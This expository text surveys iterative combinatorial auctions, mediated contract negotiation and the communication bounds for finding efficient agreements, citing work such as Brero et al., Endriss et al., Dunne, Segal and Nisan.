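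Running an auction in rounds can take a lot of work. Canada's auction of 700 MHz licences took 108 rounds over 22 business days, or about five rounds a day. Ten companies took part, and eight of them bought 97 of the 98 licences for $5.27 billion (Government of Canada, *700 MHz Spectrum Auction*, 2014). A later auction of 600 MHz licences took 54 rounds over 18 business days (Government of Canada, *600 MHz Spectrum Auction*, 2019).

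In each round, a bidder must work out which package would be most profitable at the new prices, and may get it wrong. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, cite experiments in which bidders considered only a few packages they had picked beforehand, and this lost between 4% and 11% of the possible value. They also note that the Canadian rules allowed each company at most 500 sealed bids, and several reached the limit. With 98 licences, there were about 3 × 10²⁹ possible packages.

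An auctioneer can finish sooner by raising prices in larger steps, but may then overshoot the prices that would have produced the best allocation. Asking bidders better questions is a more promising way to reduce the number of rounds.

### Auctions that learn about the bidders

Brero and colleagues designed an auction in which a program learns to predict each bidder's values. They illustrate the idea with a bidder who values one item at 1 and that item together with another at 10. A simple model would predict that the second item alone is worth 9. The prediction may be wrong, but it gives the auctioneer a reason to ask about some bundles before others. The auction has five steps:

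1. Each bidder gives its values for 50 or 60 randomly chosen bundles.
2. The program fits a separate model to each bidder's answers.
3. It finds the allocation with the highest predicted total.
4. The auctioneer asks each bidder for its value for the bundle it would receive in that allocation.
5. The program updates the models with the new answers and repeats the process until it reaches a limit on the number of queries.

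To calculate the VCG payments, the program also looks for the best allocation with one bidder left out. It bases the final allocation and payments only on values the bidders have reported, so a bad prediction can waste a query but doesn't add a false value to the calculation.

Brero and colleagues compared this auction with the clock auction in three simulated spectrum markets. In the table, efficiency is the share of the highest possible total:

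| Market | Items | Bidders | Query limit | Learning auction | Clock auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global synergy | 18 | 7 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Local synergy | 18 | 6 | 500 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Multi-region | 98 | 10 | 500 | 96.4% | 94.2% |

In the global-synergy market, the learning auction took 14 rounds instead of 234. It had an advantage there because its models, which allowed for single items and pairs, could describe the simulated preferences exactly. In the local-synergy market, most bidders cared about relatively few bundles, so clock-auction bidders could describe nearly everything that mattered with 500 extra bids. The learning auction was clearly better in the multi-region market, which resembles the Canadian auction and is the most realistic test of the three.

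The results for the clock auction also depend on the generous assumption that bidders use the sealed stage to bid on their most profitable packages at the final clock prices. When bidders only raised their earlier bids to their true values, efficiency fell to 94.0%, 91.0% and 93.4%.

Companies may find it very hard to value a random bundle of licences. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains models only on demand queries, in which bidders choose the bundle they want at given prices. If a model predicts that a bidder would choose one bundle and the bidder chooses another, the program adjusts the model. It then picks the prices that seem most likely to clear the market. In simulations, this raised efficiency by up to about nine percentage points over the clock auction.

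But some bundles never come up in answers to demand queries. Suppose two identical licences have the same price and a bidder would pay 2 for one or 5 for both. It asks for both at any price up to 2.5 each, and for nothing above that, so the auctioneer never learns that it would also pay for just one. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) prove in *Prices, Bids, Values* that in some auctions, no number of demand queries can secure much more than half of the highest possible total value, even if the bidders also report their true values for every bundle they have asked for.

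Their solution is to start with 40 demand queries and follow them with up to 60 value queries, the same order that worked best in Hwang's simulated stock trades. The table shows how much of the highest total each auction lost on average, with 100 queries per bidder:

| Market | Demand, then value | Value only | Demand only | Clock auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global synergy | 0.00% | not reported | 1.77% | 9.60% |
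| Local synergy | 0.04% | 0.39% | 8.36% | 17.44% |
| Single-region | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.41% | 0.37% |
| Multi-region | 4.81% | 7.77% | 6.94% | 7.53% |

Demand queries are useful early because each answer compares one bundle with all the others. Value queries work better once the models are good enough to identify which bundles are worth asking about. In the multi-region market, the combined method lost slightly more than the 3.6% in Brero and colleagues' test, but it used a fifth as many queries.

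The auctioneer needs to take care when switching between the two types of question. A bidder who asks for a bundle at a price of 6 has shown only that it is worth at least 6. If the auctioneer then learns that another bundle is worth exactly 7, that bundle may look better even if the first is worth 12. In the multi-region market, this mistake cut efficiency by 7.3 percentage points, and the auctioneer needed 20 value queries to recover. The auctioneer can avoid this by first asking each bidder how much it values the bundle it would currently win.

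All these results come from simulations in which bidders answered honestly and without mistakes. They are good evidence that an auctioneer can find an efficient allocation with few questions, but real companies may answer less accurately.

### Choosing prices for what they reveal

An auctioneer who wants to finish quickly might always post the prices most likely to clear the market in the next round. An earlier Bayesian auction by Brero, Lahaie and Seuken works much like this. The auctioneer starts with probabilities for the bidders' values and updates them after each answer. In one set of simulations, this auction needed 4.5 rounds on average, compared with 21.3 for an auctioneer who simply adjusted prices according to demand, even though the researchers tried 100 step sizes for the simpler method and counted only the fastest for each auction.

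Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a greedy auctioneer, who always chooses the prices most likely to clear, can take far more rounds than necessary. They construct auctions of one item between two bidders, with K possible pairs of values. Each pair has its own range of clearing prices, and the pairs with higher values are more likely, so the greedy auctioneer starts with the highest range. If that price fails, neither bidder wants the item, which rules out only one pair. This takes (K + 2)/3 rounds on average. An auctioneer who tries the middle of the remaining ranges rules out about half the remaining pairs with each failure, because both bidders want the item if their values are higher and neither does if they are lower. This takes at most log₂(K + 1) rounds, rounded up. With 1,000 possible pairs, the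 greedy auctioneer takes 334 rounds on average and the other takes at most 10.

They then trained a neural network called FastCombo to choose prices by trial and error, rewarding it for finishing whole auctions quickly. In a test with one item, the two bidders' values were 2 and 1, 4 and 3, or 6 and 5, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. A price clears this market if it lies between the two values. The Bayesian method tried 5, then 3, then 1, and took an average of

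0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.85 rounds.

FastCombo started at about 3.5. This was less likely to work immediately, but if it failed, the answers showed which price to try next, for an average of

0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.65 rounds.

The Bayesian method can do equally well here if it is set to put less weight on clearing the market exactly. The test therefore shows that FastCombo learned to ask an informative question, but not that Bayesian methods cannot ask one.

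In larger tests with ten bidders and twelve items, FastCombo's main advantage was computing time. The Bayesian method needed roughly 300 to 900 times as much computation to choose prices during an auction, not counting the time spent training FastCombo beforehand. But FastCombo cleared slightly fewer auctions and needed more rounds in three of the four types of market. In one type, it averaged 7.95 rounds, compared with 4.54 for the Bayesian method.

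The computing time would hardly matter in a sale like Canada's. FastCombo averaged at most 35 milliseconds per auction, so 900 times as much would be about half a minute, while the companies took 22 days. Computing time could matter if software ran thousands of small auctions and also responded for the bidders.

FastCombo is also restricted to bidders who each want a single bundle, which the auctioneer knows from the start, so the network only has to learn how much each bidder would pay. Even with these restrictions, item prices that clear the market existed in only about 72% of the auctions of one type. Paul Tosta and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for large spectrum auctions, where companies can choose from many packages.

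### How these auctions still differ from mediation

The auction designed by Brero and colleagues is close to mediation. The program drafts an allocation, the auctioneer asks the bidders about it, and their answers shape the next draft. But each bidder considers only its own bundle, while a clause in an agreement binds both parties, so the price loop needs some changes.

One way to adapt it is to let the parties pay each other for clauses. Suppose that in the example with clauses A, B and C, a mediator asks both parties which contract they would choose. If only one party wants a clause, the mediator raises the amount that party must pay the other for it by 1.25. In the table, a positive price is a payment from party 1 to party 2, and a negative price is a payment the other way:

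| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Party 1 wants | Party 2 wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AC | AB |
| 2 | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 | ABC | BC |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | ABC | AB |
| 4 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 2.5 | ABC | ABC |

Party 1 pays party 2 a net 2.5, and both end up with 4.5. They have found the contract with the highest total without reporting any utilities. As with items, though, suitable prices may not exist. If one party wants A and B together or not at all, and the other wants exactly one of them, no clause prices will make both choose the same contract.

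The loop is also no use to parties who can't pay each other, such as two governments negotiating a border or two departments of the same organisation. Mediators who use votes or rankings can still help them.

Auctioneers also have less freedom than human mediators to change the procedure as they go. Canada settled its bidding rules before the sale, and Industry Canada's *Licensing Framework for Mobile Broadband Services (MBS)* records the companies' arguments over which combinations of frequency blocks a package could include. Once bidding starts, a company can't ask for a licence that is not on the list, and activity rules may prevent it from returning to a larger package it gave up earlier. Software mediators follow fixed rules too, but a human mediator can add an issue, split one in two or reword a clause when the talks get stuck.

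## Whether step-by-step improvement reaches the frontier

Endriss and colleagues proved that if a mediator keeps proposing changes that help somebody and hurt nobody, the parties will end up with an efficient contract, as long as the mediator can propose changes of any size. They also proved that for almost any particular change, if the rules exclude it, there are parties whose talks will stop before they reach an efficient contract.

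### The convergence theorem

Endriss and colleagues wrote about agents who exchange items, but their proof works for any finite set of contracts. They call a change *cooperatively rational* if at least one party gains and no party loses. Suppose the parties keep making such changes, in any order, until none is left. The theorem states that the contract they end with is Pareto-efficient. The proof has three steps:

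1. Each change raises the total utility, because somebody gains and nobody loses. The talks therefore never return to a contract they have left.
2. The number of contracts is finite, so the talks must stop at some point.
3. Suppose they stopped at an inefficient contract. Some other contract would dominate it, and moving straight to that contract would help somebody and hurt nobody. The parties would still have had a change to make, so the talks would not have stopped.

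A single large change could take the parties to an efficient contract, so it is unsurprising that they can reach one. The theorem is useful because it also shows that they can still reach one after accepting the wrong change early on.

The talks over clauses A, B and C stopped at C because the mediator changed one clause at a time. If it could also add A and B together, both parties would accept ABC, which gives them 7 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. In this example, changes of up to two clauses are enough to reach the frontier from any starting contract.

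The parties must also be willing to accept changes that make no difference to them. For example, a party with an item it doesn't need has to give it away for nothing. If every party insisted on gaining from every change, the talks could stop even though one of them could still gain without making the others worse off.

Payments solve this problem, because whoever wants the item can offer a token sum for it. They also strengthen the guarantee. With suitable payments, the parties will accept any change that raises the total, so by the same argument the talks end at the contract with the highest total. In the example, talks that can stop at AB without money continue to ABC with it. This assumes that each party has enough cash, sometimes almost as much as it gains over the whole negotiation, and that the parties don't miss a good deal by understating their interest to get a better price.

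### When the rules exclude some changes

However, Endriss and colleagues show that for almost any deal, there are preferences and a starting allocation from which the agents cannot reach an efficient allocation without making exactly that deal. The only exceptions are deals that split into separate deals between different groups of agents. For example, if agent 1 gives an item to agent 2 while agent 3 gives one to agent 4, the two transfers can happen separately.

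The proof takes any other deal and constructs preferences in which every bundle is worth either 0 or 1. Each agent values its bundle in the target allocation at 1. Each agent also values its starting bundle at 1, except for one agent whose bundle the deal would change, who values it at 0. All other bundles are worth 0. With n agents, the total is n at the target, n − 1 at the start and at most n − 1 everywhere else. The target is therefore the only improvement, and only that deal leads to it.

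Endriss, Maudet and colleagues described an early version of the two results as "encouraging and daunting at the same time" in *On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources* (2003).

Such a case is even easier to construct for a contract, because every clause affects every party. Suppose that 50 clauses form a package. The complete package is worth 1 to each party, but any incomplete version is worth −1. Starting from no deal, the parties will only accept adding all 50 clauses at once. A mediator who can change at most 49 clauses at a time would never get them to an agreement.

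Smaller changes are enough for some preferences. If an item's value to an agent doesn't depend on which other items the agent holds, agents who can pay each other reach the highest total value by trading one item at a time. If items affect each other's value only within separate groups of at most k items, deals of up to k items are enough.

Without payments, changing one clause at a time can fail to reach the frontier even when the clauses are independent. Suppose one clause gives party 1 three points and takes one from party 2, while another does the reverse. Each party would reject the clause that takes a point from it, but including both clauses gives each party two points. Endriss and colleagues found that one-at-a-time changes can work without payments when agents are allocating items. If each agent values every item at either 0 or 1 and adds up these values, agents can reach the highest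 total by giving away, one at a time, items they value at 0.

### Sandholm's types of deal

Endriss and colleagues use a classification of deals that Sandholm developed for agents who reassign tasks among themselves:

| Type | What changes hands |
| --- | --- |
| Single-item | One item goes from one agent to another |
| Cluster | Several items go from one agent to another |
| Swap | Two agents exchange one item each |
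| Multi-party | Any number of agents take part, and each gives at most one item to each of the others |
| Combined | Any number of agents exchange any number of items |

In one example, only a cluster deal works. Agent 1 holds two items, which it values at 2 and 3 separately and 7 together. Agent 2 values either item at 3 and the pair at 8. If agent 1 sells one item, it loses 4 or 5 points, depending on which one, and agent 2 gains only 3, so no price benefits both. But if agent 2 buys the pair for 7.5, both agents gain half a point.

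In other cases, the agents need to trade in a circle. Suppose three agents can each use only one item, and each holds the item the next one wants. In any exchange between two of them, one gets an item it can't use. All three gain if they all pass their items on at the same time.

A mediator can make similar changes to a contract, even though clauses don't belong to anyone. It can add several clauses at once or exchange one clause for another. Starting from BC in the three-clause example, it has to replace C with A to reach AB. By the converse theorem, even a mediator that used all the simpler types would sometimes get stuck at an inefficient contract. Only combined deals, which include every possible change, guarantee an efficient result.

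### How long the talks can take

Small changes can also lead to an efficient agreement by a very long route. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, constructs cases in which every acceptable sequence of single-item deals is exponentially long. The four-item version also works for a contract with four optional clauses, numbered 1 to 4. Suppose that party 2 is indifferent between all contracts, and that party 1 gains a point from each of these changes:

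add 1, add 3, add 2, remove 1, add 4, remove 3, add 1 again.

At every point, any other change to a single clause would make party 1 worse off, so the talks take seven steps to reach a contract with clauses 1, 2 and 4. The mediator could have proposed that contract in one step.

In general, with m items and m at least 7, the agents may need at least

(77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2

single-item deals. For 20 items, that is 315,390 deals, although they could move every item directly to its final owner in at most 20 transfers. The result holds with or without payments. It is also NP-hard to find out whether an acceptable sequence of single-item deals exists at all, even for two agents who can pay each other and never lose by receiving an extra item.

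Limiting the number of agents in a deal can have a similar effect. Dunne describes cases in which five agents could make a change in one deal, but would need exponentially many deals if each could involve only four of them. If each deal could involve only three, no sequence of deals would achieve the change.

Dunne acknowledges that the preferences in the basic construction are highly artificial. If extra items never make an agent worse off, the bound is slightly weaker but still exponential. Hill-climbers soon got stuck in simulations by Klein and colleagues, which suggests that stopping too early is the more common problem.

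### Finding the right change

A mediator who wants the guarantee has to consider large changes, and there are far more of them than small ones. For a draft with 50 yes-or-no clauses, the numbers are:

| Clauses changed at once | Possible changes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 |
| up to 2 | 1,275 |
| up to 3 | 20,875 |
| up to 5 | 2,369,935 |
| any number | about 10¹⁵ |

The last row includes every other possible contract. If the mediator knows nothing about the parties' preferences, it must check every one of these contracts before it can be sure that a draft is efficient. In the 50-clause example, the parties would reject every incomplete version of the package, and their votes would give no hint that the complete one was better. The convergence theorem guarantees that an improvement exists whenever the draft is inefficient, but finding it can be as hard as finding the best contract from scratch.

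A program can search for some large changes efficiently. *K-Swaps* presents an algorithm that finds all exchanges of a certain kind, involving several tasks and agents, that lower a team's total cost. Each agent typically has to share only a small part of its own calculations. These exchanges significantly improved the results of several existing task-assignment methods. But the agents work as a team, so they don't have to worry that the others will misuse what they share.

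Another way to avoid getting stuck is to accept a temporary loss. Dunne gives two reasons a cautious agent might refuse. The other side may stop trading before it makes up for the loss, and the agent may not look far enough ahead to see that an item will become useful. The first reason is weaker when the parties are revising a draft, because they don't have to carry out any of it until they sign.

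The mediators in the earlier sections deal with the search problem in different ways, so they reach the frontier under different conditions:

| Method | Condition for reaching the frontier |
| --- | --- |
| Small steps in a direction that suits both parties | The issues are continuous, the possible contracts form a convex set, and the utilities are smooth and concave |
| Votes on one clause at a time | The first draft and the order of proposals happen to lead there |
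| Annealing with strong and weak votes | The random search happens to find an efficient contract |
| Exact search by splitting the contract | The mediator knows which issues interact, there are few links between them, and the parties report their true values |
| Private rankings of partial contracts | Each party can work out the best way to complete any partial contract |

Random search has the weakest guarantee but needs the fewest assumptions about preferences. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, it came close to the highest total utility, but the mediator could not tell this from the votes. A mediator who splits the contract can tell when it has found the best one, if its information is right. It may also be easier to ask the parties which issues are connected than to find out whether their utilities are concave, so splitting seems the better choice when few issues are connected.

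### Auctions that can only raise prices

Auctions with rising prices can also miss the best allocation, as in Blumrosen and Nisan's example with two unknown values. In that example, the auctioneer could learn the second value by restarting the auction, but this quickly becomes impractical with many items.

In a larger case, finding the best allocation depends on knowing which bundle of half the items a particular bidder values highly. Each run can reveal something about only one bundle of that size, and 20 items form 184,756 bundles of ten. Blumrosen and Nisan prove that the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the number of items, even if the auctioneer only wants to guarantee more than two thirds of the highest total value.

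Such cases can arise even if only one bidder has unusual preferences. Auctions with item prices work when all bidders treat the items as substitutes. But Blumrosen and Nisan show that for almost any such group, adding one suitable bidder means that no auction with rising item prices is sure to find the best allocation. The only exception is when the original group as a whole values the items at exactly the sum of their separate values.

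Pricing whole bundles doesn't solve the problem if every bidder sees the same prices. Blumrosen and Nisan show this with four items, a, b, c and d:

| | Bundles worth 2 | Bundle with an unknown value between 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bidder 1 | ac, bd | cd |
| Bidder 2 | ab, cd | bd |

The auctioneer must either give cd to bidder 1 and ab to bidder 2, or give ac to bidder 1 and bd to bidder 2. The better choice depends on which is higher, bidder 1's value for cd or bidder 2's value for bd, and the auctioneer knows neither. Bidder 1 will ask for cd only if bd costs more than 1. But at that price bidder 2 will never ask for bd, so its value for bd stays hidden. If the auctioneer raises the price of cd first, bidder 1's value for cd stays hidden in the same way. The auctioneer could learn both values by charging the two bidders different prices. If everyone faces the same prices, the share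 of the highest total value that an auction can guarantee has the same low limit as with item prices.

These results hold even if bidders answer honestly, prices rise in tiny steps and the auctioneer has unlimited computing power, so better software can't remove the limits. But the results are worst-case and apply only to auctions that rely on demand queries at rising prices. An auctioneer who also asks value queries can get the missing information directly.

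### A test on Wi-Fi channels

Romero, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Mediated and Unmediated Agent-Based Negotiation in Wi-Fi Channel Assignment*, tested whether a mediator improves the outcome. They simulated a five-storey building with 40 flats, each with a Wi-Fi access point that could use one of 11 channels. This gave 11⁴⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴¹, possible assignments. Two or four software agents controlled the access points, and each agent's utility was the total data rate of the devices connected to its access points. The issues (the channel choices) were interdependent because nearby access points interfere with each other when their channels overlap.

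In the mediated version, the mediator started with a random assignment and made 3,000 proposals, one at a time, each to move one access point to another channel. The agents voted as annealers, and the mediator kept a change only if all of them accepted it.

In the unmediated version, each agent ran its own simulated annealing search in private. It stored each assignment it found with its own utility and an estimate of the other agents' utility. The agents then negotiated for up to 50 rounds, starting with high demands and gradually lowering them. Each agent proposed the assignment with the highest estimated utility for the others among those that met its current demand. In negotiations between two agents, they alternated offers, while groups of four pooled their proposals and voted on them.

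The table shows the average total data rate over 20 runs, with confidence intervals:

| Devices per access point | Agents | Mediated | Unmediated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1,670 ± 50 | 1,655 ± 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,755 ± 36 | 1,646 ± 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,527 ± 94 | 2,525 ± 43 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,656 ± 83 | 2,421 ± 46 |

The researchers also tested six devices per access point, but the published figures are identical to those for four, probably because of a printing error.

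The mediator made almost no difference with two agents, but with four, the total was about 7% higher with a mediator in one building and 10% higher in the other. Romero and colleagues conclude that negotiating without a mediator has "no performance cost", but their figures for four agents don't support this. The unmediated agents did divide the data rate slightly more evenly in the building with four devices per access point, and they needed about 50 messages instead of 3,000.

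The unmediated agents also had an advantage that parties to a contract often lack, because they could estimate the others' utilities from the approximate positions of devices in the building, which were typically off by less than two metres. A buyer can't estimate a supplier's costs this way. The mediated agents voluntarily accepted temporary losses, and Klein and colleagues found that a hill-climber can exploit agents who do this. The experiment doesn't show how close either method came to the frontier, because the researchers didn't compare the results with the best possible assignment.

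They didn't test a sealed auction either. The simulations by Fujita, Ito and Klein come closer to comparing a sealed auction with mediation on the same problems, because their baseline was a one-shot auction. Bidding in rounds produced less total utility, but the version with representatives reached agreement more reliably when there were many parties.

But the bidders in that auction reported only part of their preferences. A centre that had complete, honest reports and could solve the optimisation problem exactly would always find the highest total. A mediator can therefore produce a more efficient agreement only when the reports would be incomplete or wrong, or when the centre can't solve the problem exactly.

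## How much must be disclosed to find an efficient agreement

Full reports of the parties' preferences can be long, hard to prepare and open to misuse. In *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, Segal (2006) therefore asks how little information a centre needs to find an efficient agreement if everyone answers honestly.

### Counting the bits in a simple sale

Segal's simplest example has one object and two people, each of whom values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The object should go to whoever values it more, or to either person if they tie. Computer scientists measure communication in *bits*. Each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so naming one of four values takes two bits.

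| Procedure | Most bits needed |
| --- | --- |
| Both people report their values | 4 |
| Person 1 reports a value, and person 2 says who should get the object | 3 |
| Ascending auction | 3 |
| Person 1 says only "low" or "high", and person 2 says who should get the object | 2 |

In the auction, the price starts at 0 and the two people take turns, beginning with person 2. Each says "raise" if the object is worth more to them than the current price, and otherwise says "stop" and loses the object. The auction takes at most three answers, and only one if person 2 values the object at 0.

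In the last procedure, "low" means that person 1 values the object at 0 or 1, and "high" means 2 or 3. Person 2 takes the object after hearing "low" unless they value it at 0, and after hearing "high" only if they value it at 3. The object always goes to someone who values it most, and person 1's exact value stays hidden.

No procedure can guarantee an efficient outcome with only one bit. Suppose that both people value the object at 1 and it goes to person 2. The answers have to show that person 1's value isn't higher than person 2's, so they must rule out any value above 1 for person 1 and any value below 1 for person 2. In effect, they reveal a price of 1, at which person 2 is willing to buy and person 1 is willing not to. Ties at 0, 2 and 3 each need their own price in the same way, so the procedure needs at least four possible endings, which takes two bits.

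The same argument limits the savings when there are more possible values. With 1,024 values, two full reports take 20 bits, and no procedure can guarantee an efficient result with fewer than 10. Asking one person for a value and letting the other decide takes 11 bits. No choice of questions can save more than half the bits in the worst case.

### Proving that an agreement is efficient

A centre that asks questions one by one doesn't have to learn everything about the parties to find the best outcome. It can stop once the answers rule out every better agreement. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, use this to distinguish the problem from ordinary machine learning, where the aim would be to learn each bidder's preferences in full.

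Checking that an agreement is efficient is called *verification*. To study verification separately from the search for an agreement, Segal imagines an all-knowing helper who announces an agreement with a proof that it is efficient. Each party checks the proof against its own preferences and accepts or rejects it. Any procedure that finds an efficient agreement also supplies such a proof, because the helper could read out the answers the parties would have given. The parties must therefore disclose at least as much information as the shortest proof contains.

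These proofs rely on *budget sets*. A party's budget set is a list of alternatives that the party confirms it likes no better than the proposed agreement. If the proposal is AB in the example with clauses A, B and C, party 1 can confirm that it likes AB at least as much as no deal, A, B, C or BC, and party 2 can confirm the same for no deal, AC and ABC. Every other contract is on at least one of the two lists, so none is better for both parties. No deal is on both lists, so both parties also consent to AB. Neither party has given a number, and party 1 hasn't had to say how it ranks AC and ABC.

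To prove that a contract has the highest total utility, the helper also needs *supporting prices*, at which every party would choose that contract. In the earlier example, where the two parties paid each other for clauses, both chose ABC at the final prices, and each got a net utility of 4.5. No contract gives either party more at those prices, and the payments cancel out, so no contract can have a total utility above 9. The proof uses three prices, while full reports contain fourteen numbers.

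A short proof can still be hard to find. The centre could try every possible proof until all the parties accept one, but the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of length. Segal describes problems in which finding an efficient agreement takes exponentially more communication than verifying it.

How much bidders must disclose also depends on which questions the centre may ask. Prices are always enough to prove that an allocation has the highest total value, but they can be a poor way to find one. Segal reports an allocation problem, constructed with Nisan, that bidders can solve with a number of bits proportional to the number of items, while an auctioneer using only demand queries would need exponentially many queries.

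### Efficiency alone is cheap

If the only goal is Pareto efficiency, the centre can ask one party for its favourite contract. Any other contract would make that party worse off, so its favourite is efficient. If it has several favourites, the other parties can choose among them. Naming a contract takes one bit per clause, or 50 bits for 50 clauses. Either party could have named the 50-clause package that a mediator proposing small changes would never have reached.

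In the three-clause example, party 1's favourite is AC, which party 2 would refuse to sign. A procedure that only has to be efficient can ignore every party but one, so it needs little disclosure, but it doesn't help parties who are free to walk away.

One way to also get consent is to ask party 2 which contracts it would accept and let party 1 choose its favourite among them. Party 2 would accept B, C, AB, BC and ABC, and party 1 would pick ABC. The result is always efficient, because party 2 would also have accepted any contract that both parties preferred, and party 1 would have picked that one instead. Party 2's seven yes-or-no answers take seven bits and party 1's choice among eight contracts takes three, for a total of ten.

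Segal (2005), in *The Communication Requirements of Social Choice Rules and Supporting Budget Sets*, proved that hardly any improvement on this is possible when the parties could have any preferences at all. With n parties and K contracts, counting no deal, a procedure that always finds an efficient contract acceptable to everyone needs at least

(K − 2) log₂ n + log₂(n + K − 1)

bits. For two parties and eight contracts, this comes to 9.2, so ten bits is the least that can work. For 50 clauses, it comes to about 10¹⁵, compared with 50 bits for efficiency without consent.

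Knowing which side each term favours does little to reduce how much the parties must disclose. Segal considers two parties bargaining over yes-or-no terms when everyone knows that, other things being equal, party 1 wants each term in and party 2 wants it out. The parties may still disagree about which combinations are worth having. If the existing contract contains half of the terms, finding an efficient replacement that both accept takes, in the worst case, at least 184,755 bits for 20 terms and about 126 trillion for 50. Li and colleagues needed only 411 comparisons for 100 issues, but their simulated parties' preferences followed simple rules.

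Fairness can require information that supporting prices leave out. Suppose that the parties want the highest total and an equal share of it. At ABC, which they value at 7 and 2, party 1 should pay 2.5 to party 2. If party 1 valued ABC at 9 instead, the same prices would still support ABC, but an equal split would need a payment of 3.5. Segal makes this point with the sale of one object, where the price shows that the winner values the object at that price or more, but not how much more. To divide the total equally, the centre would need each party's value for the chosen contract. That is only one number per party, so most of the disclosure would still be needed to find the highest total.

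### Why the highest total can require so much

Nisan and Segal proved that a centre looking for the highest total value must gather enough information to calculate supporting prices, even if it never mentions prices and all the parties are honest.

Suppose two parties' answers prove that contract x has the highest total utility. Each party's answers may be consistent with many columns of utilities. For every other contract k, let p₁(k) be the most that party 1 could gain by moving from x to k in any column consistent with its answers, and let p₂(k) be the same for party 2.

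Each party answered on the basis of its own preferences, so any column that fits party 1's answers could occur together with any column that fits party 2's. If p₁(k) + p₂(k) were above zero, k could have a higher total than x, and the answers would not have proved that x was best. So, for every k,

p₁(k) + p₂(k) ≤ 0.

These amounts are supporting prices. If each party had to pay its amount to move from x to k, neither would want to move. The centre could not make money by switching to k either, since the two payments add up to zero or less.

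To see how many prices this can take, suppose party 2 loses whatever party 1 gains by moving from one contract to another, so all contracts have the same total. Neither party's price for k can be lower than its true gain, and the two gains add up to zero. Since the two prices can't add up to more than zero, each must equal that party's true gain. The answers therefore reveal party 1's whole column.

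The centre can't know in advance that it isn't facing such a case. A procedure that always finds the highest total therefore needs to be able to convey every column that party 1 might have. With n parties and K contracts, the minimum is

(n − 1)(K − 1)

numbers. In the three-clause example, this is seven. Party 1 could report its values for the seven contracts other than no deal, and party 2 could add its own values and announce the winner. This halves the fourteen numbers in two full reports, but only because party 2 does the calculation and keeps its column private. Three clause prices happened to be enough for the table in the example. Other tables have no supporting clause prices, and a procedure that has to work for all of them must be able to set a separate price for every contract.

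If bidders' preferences are unrestricted, finding an efficient allocation in a combinatorial auction with two bidders requires at least one price for each bundle. With 30 items, that is over a billion numbers, as many as one bidder would have to send in a sealed auction. This minimum applies to any procedure, including mediation and auctions in rounds, so using rounds doesn't substantially reduce how much must be disclosed in the worst case.

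Accepting an imperfect result doesn't reduce the necessary disclosure much. With two bidders, an auctioneer can guarantee half of the highest possible total value by selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder. Nisan and Segal proved that any better guarantee can require a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 40 items, the minimum is about 16 gigabytes.

Suppose that two parties are choosing among K possible contracts. Each privately approves of some and not others, and a contract is worth 1 to a party that approves of it and 0 to one that doesn't. A party that approves of any contract can secure a total value of at least 1 by naming it. According to Segal, a procedure that guarantees more than this, by always finding a contract that both approve of when one exists, needs at least K − 1 bits of communication, or almost one bit for every possible contract.

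Nisan and Segal consider communication a more serious obstacle than the difficulty of choosing the winners, because better software doesn't help an auctioneer who lacks the necessary information. They compare their theorem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of ranking options by vote can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in all cases. Arrow's result led researchers to ask which voting methods work for which preferences. Nisan and Segal likewise want the designer of a combinatorial auction to specify the preferences it is meant for, rather than dismiss such auctions as useless.

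### Preferences that need fewer questions

If bidders treat the items as substitutes, the auctioneer needs only one price per item to prove that an allocation is best. For 30 items, that is 30 prices instead of about a billion, one for each possible bundle. Nisan and Segal describe a procedure that finds such prices with communication that grows only polynomially with the number of items.

This exception is narrow. If each additional item is worth less to a bidder the more items it already has, but its preferences otherwise follow no pattern, finding the best allocation can again take exponential communication. The auctioneer can still guarantee half of the highest total value by offering the items one at a time and giving each to the bidder who reports the largest gain from it. With ten bidders and 40 items, this takes 400 reported numbers, while selling everything as one lot guarantees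 only a tenth of the highest total value.

When the items for sale are identical, accepting a slightly less efficient allocation can greatly reduce how much bidders must disclose. With a million items, finding the exact optimum can take a million numbers from a bidder, one for each quantity it might receive. If each bidder instead rounds its values down to hundredths of the most that anyone could pay for the whole lot, its rounded value can rise at most 100 times as the quantity increases. The bidder only has to report the quantities at which it rises. Each takes 20 bits, so a bidder reports at most 2,000 bits. With two bidders, rounding reduces the total value of the allocation by less than 2% of that maximum price.

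Known structure reduces disclosure in the same way. A mediator who knows that 50 clauses have only 50 links between them can calculate every utility from 100 numbers per party.

For other kinds of preferences, researchers have worked out what share of the highest total can be guaranteed with a practical amount of communication. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) summarises these limits and adds new ones. With m items and unrestricted preferences, the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. When extra items bring smaller and smaller gains, the best guarantee is somewhere between 63% and 82%, which improves on the 50% that Nisan and Segal cited.

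Qiu and colleagues then asked what happens if some additional bidders have preferences simple enough to report in full, such as wanting one particular bundle and nothing else. One might expect these bidders to make no difference, since the auctioneer can just ask them what they want. But they make the problem harder:

| Preferences of the complex bidders | Best guarantee without simple bidders | Best guarantee with simple bidders |
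| --- | --- | --- |
| Two bundles are never worth more together than separately | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A bundle's value is the highest of its totals on several price lists | 63% | 1/2 |

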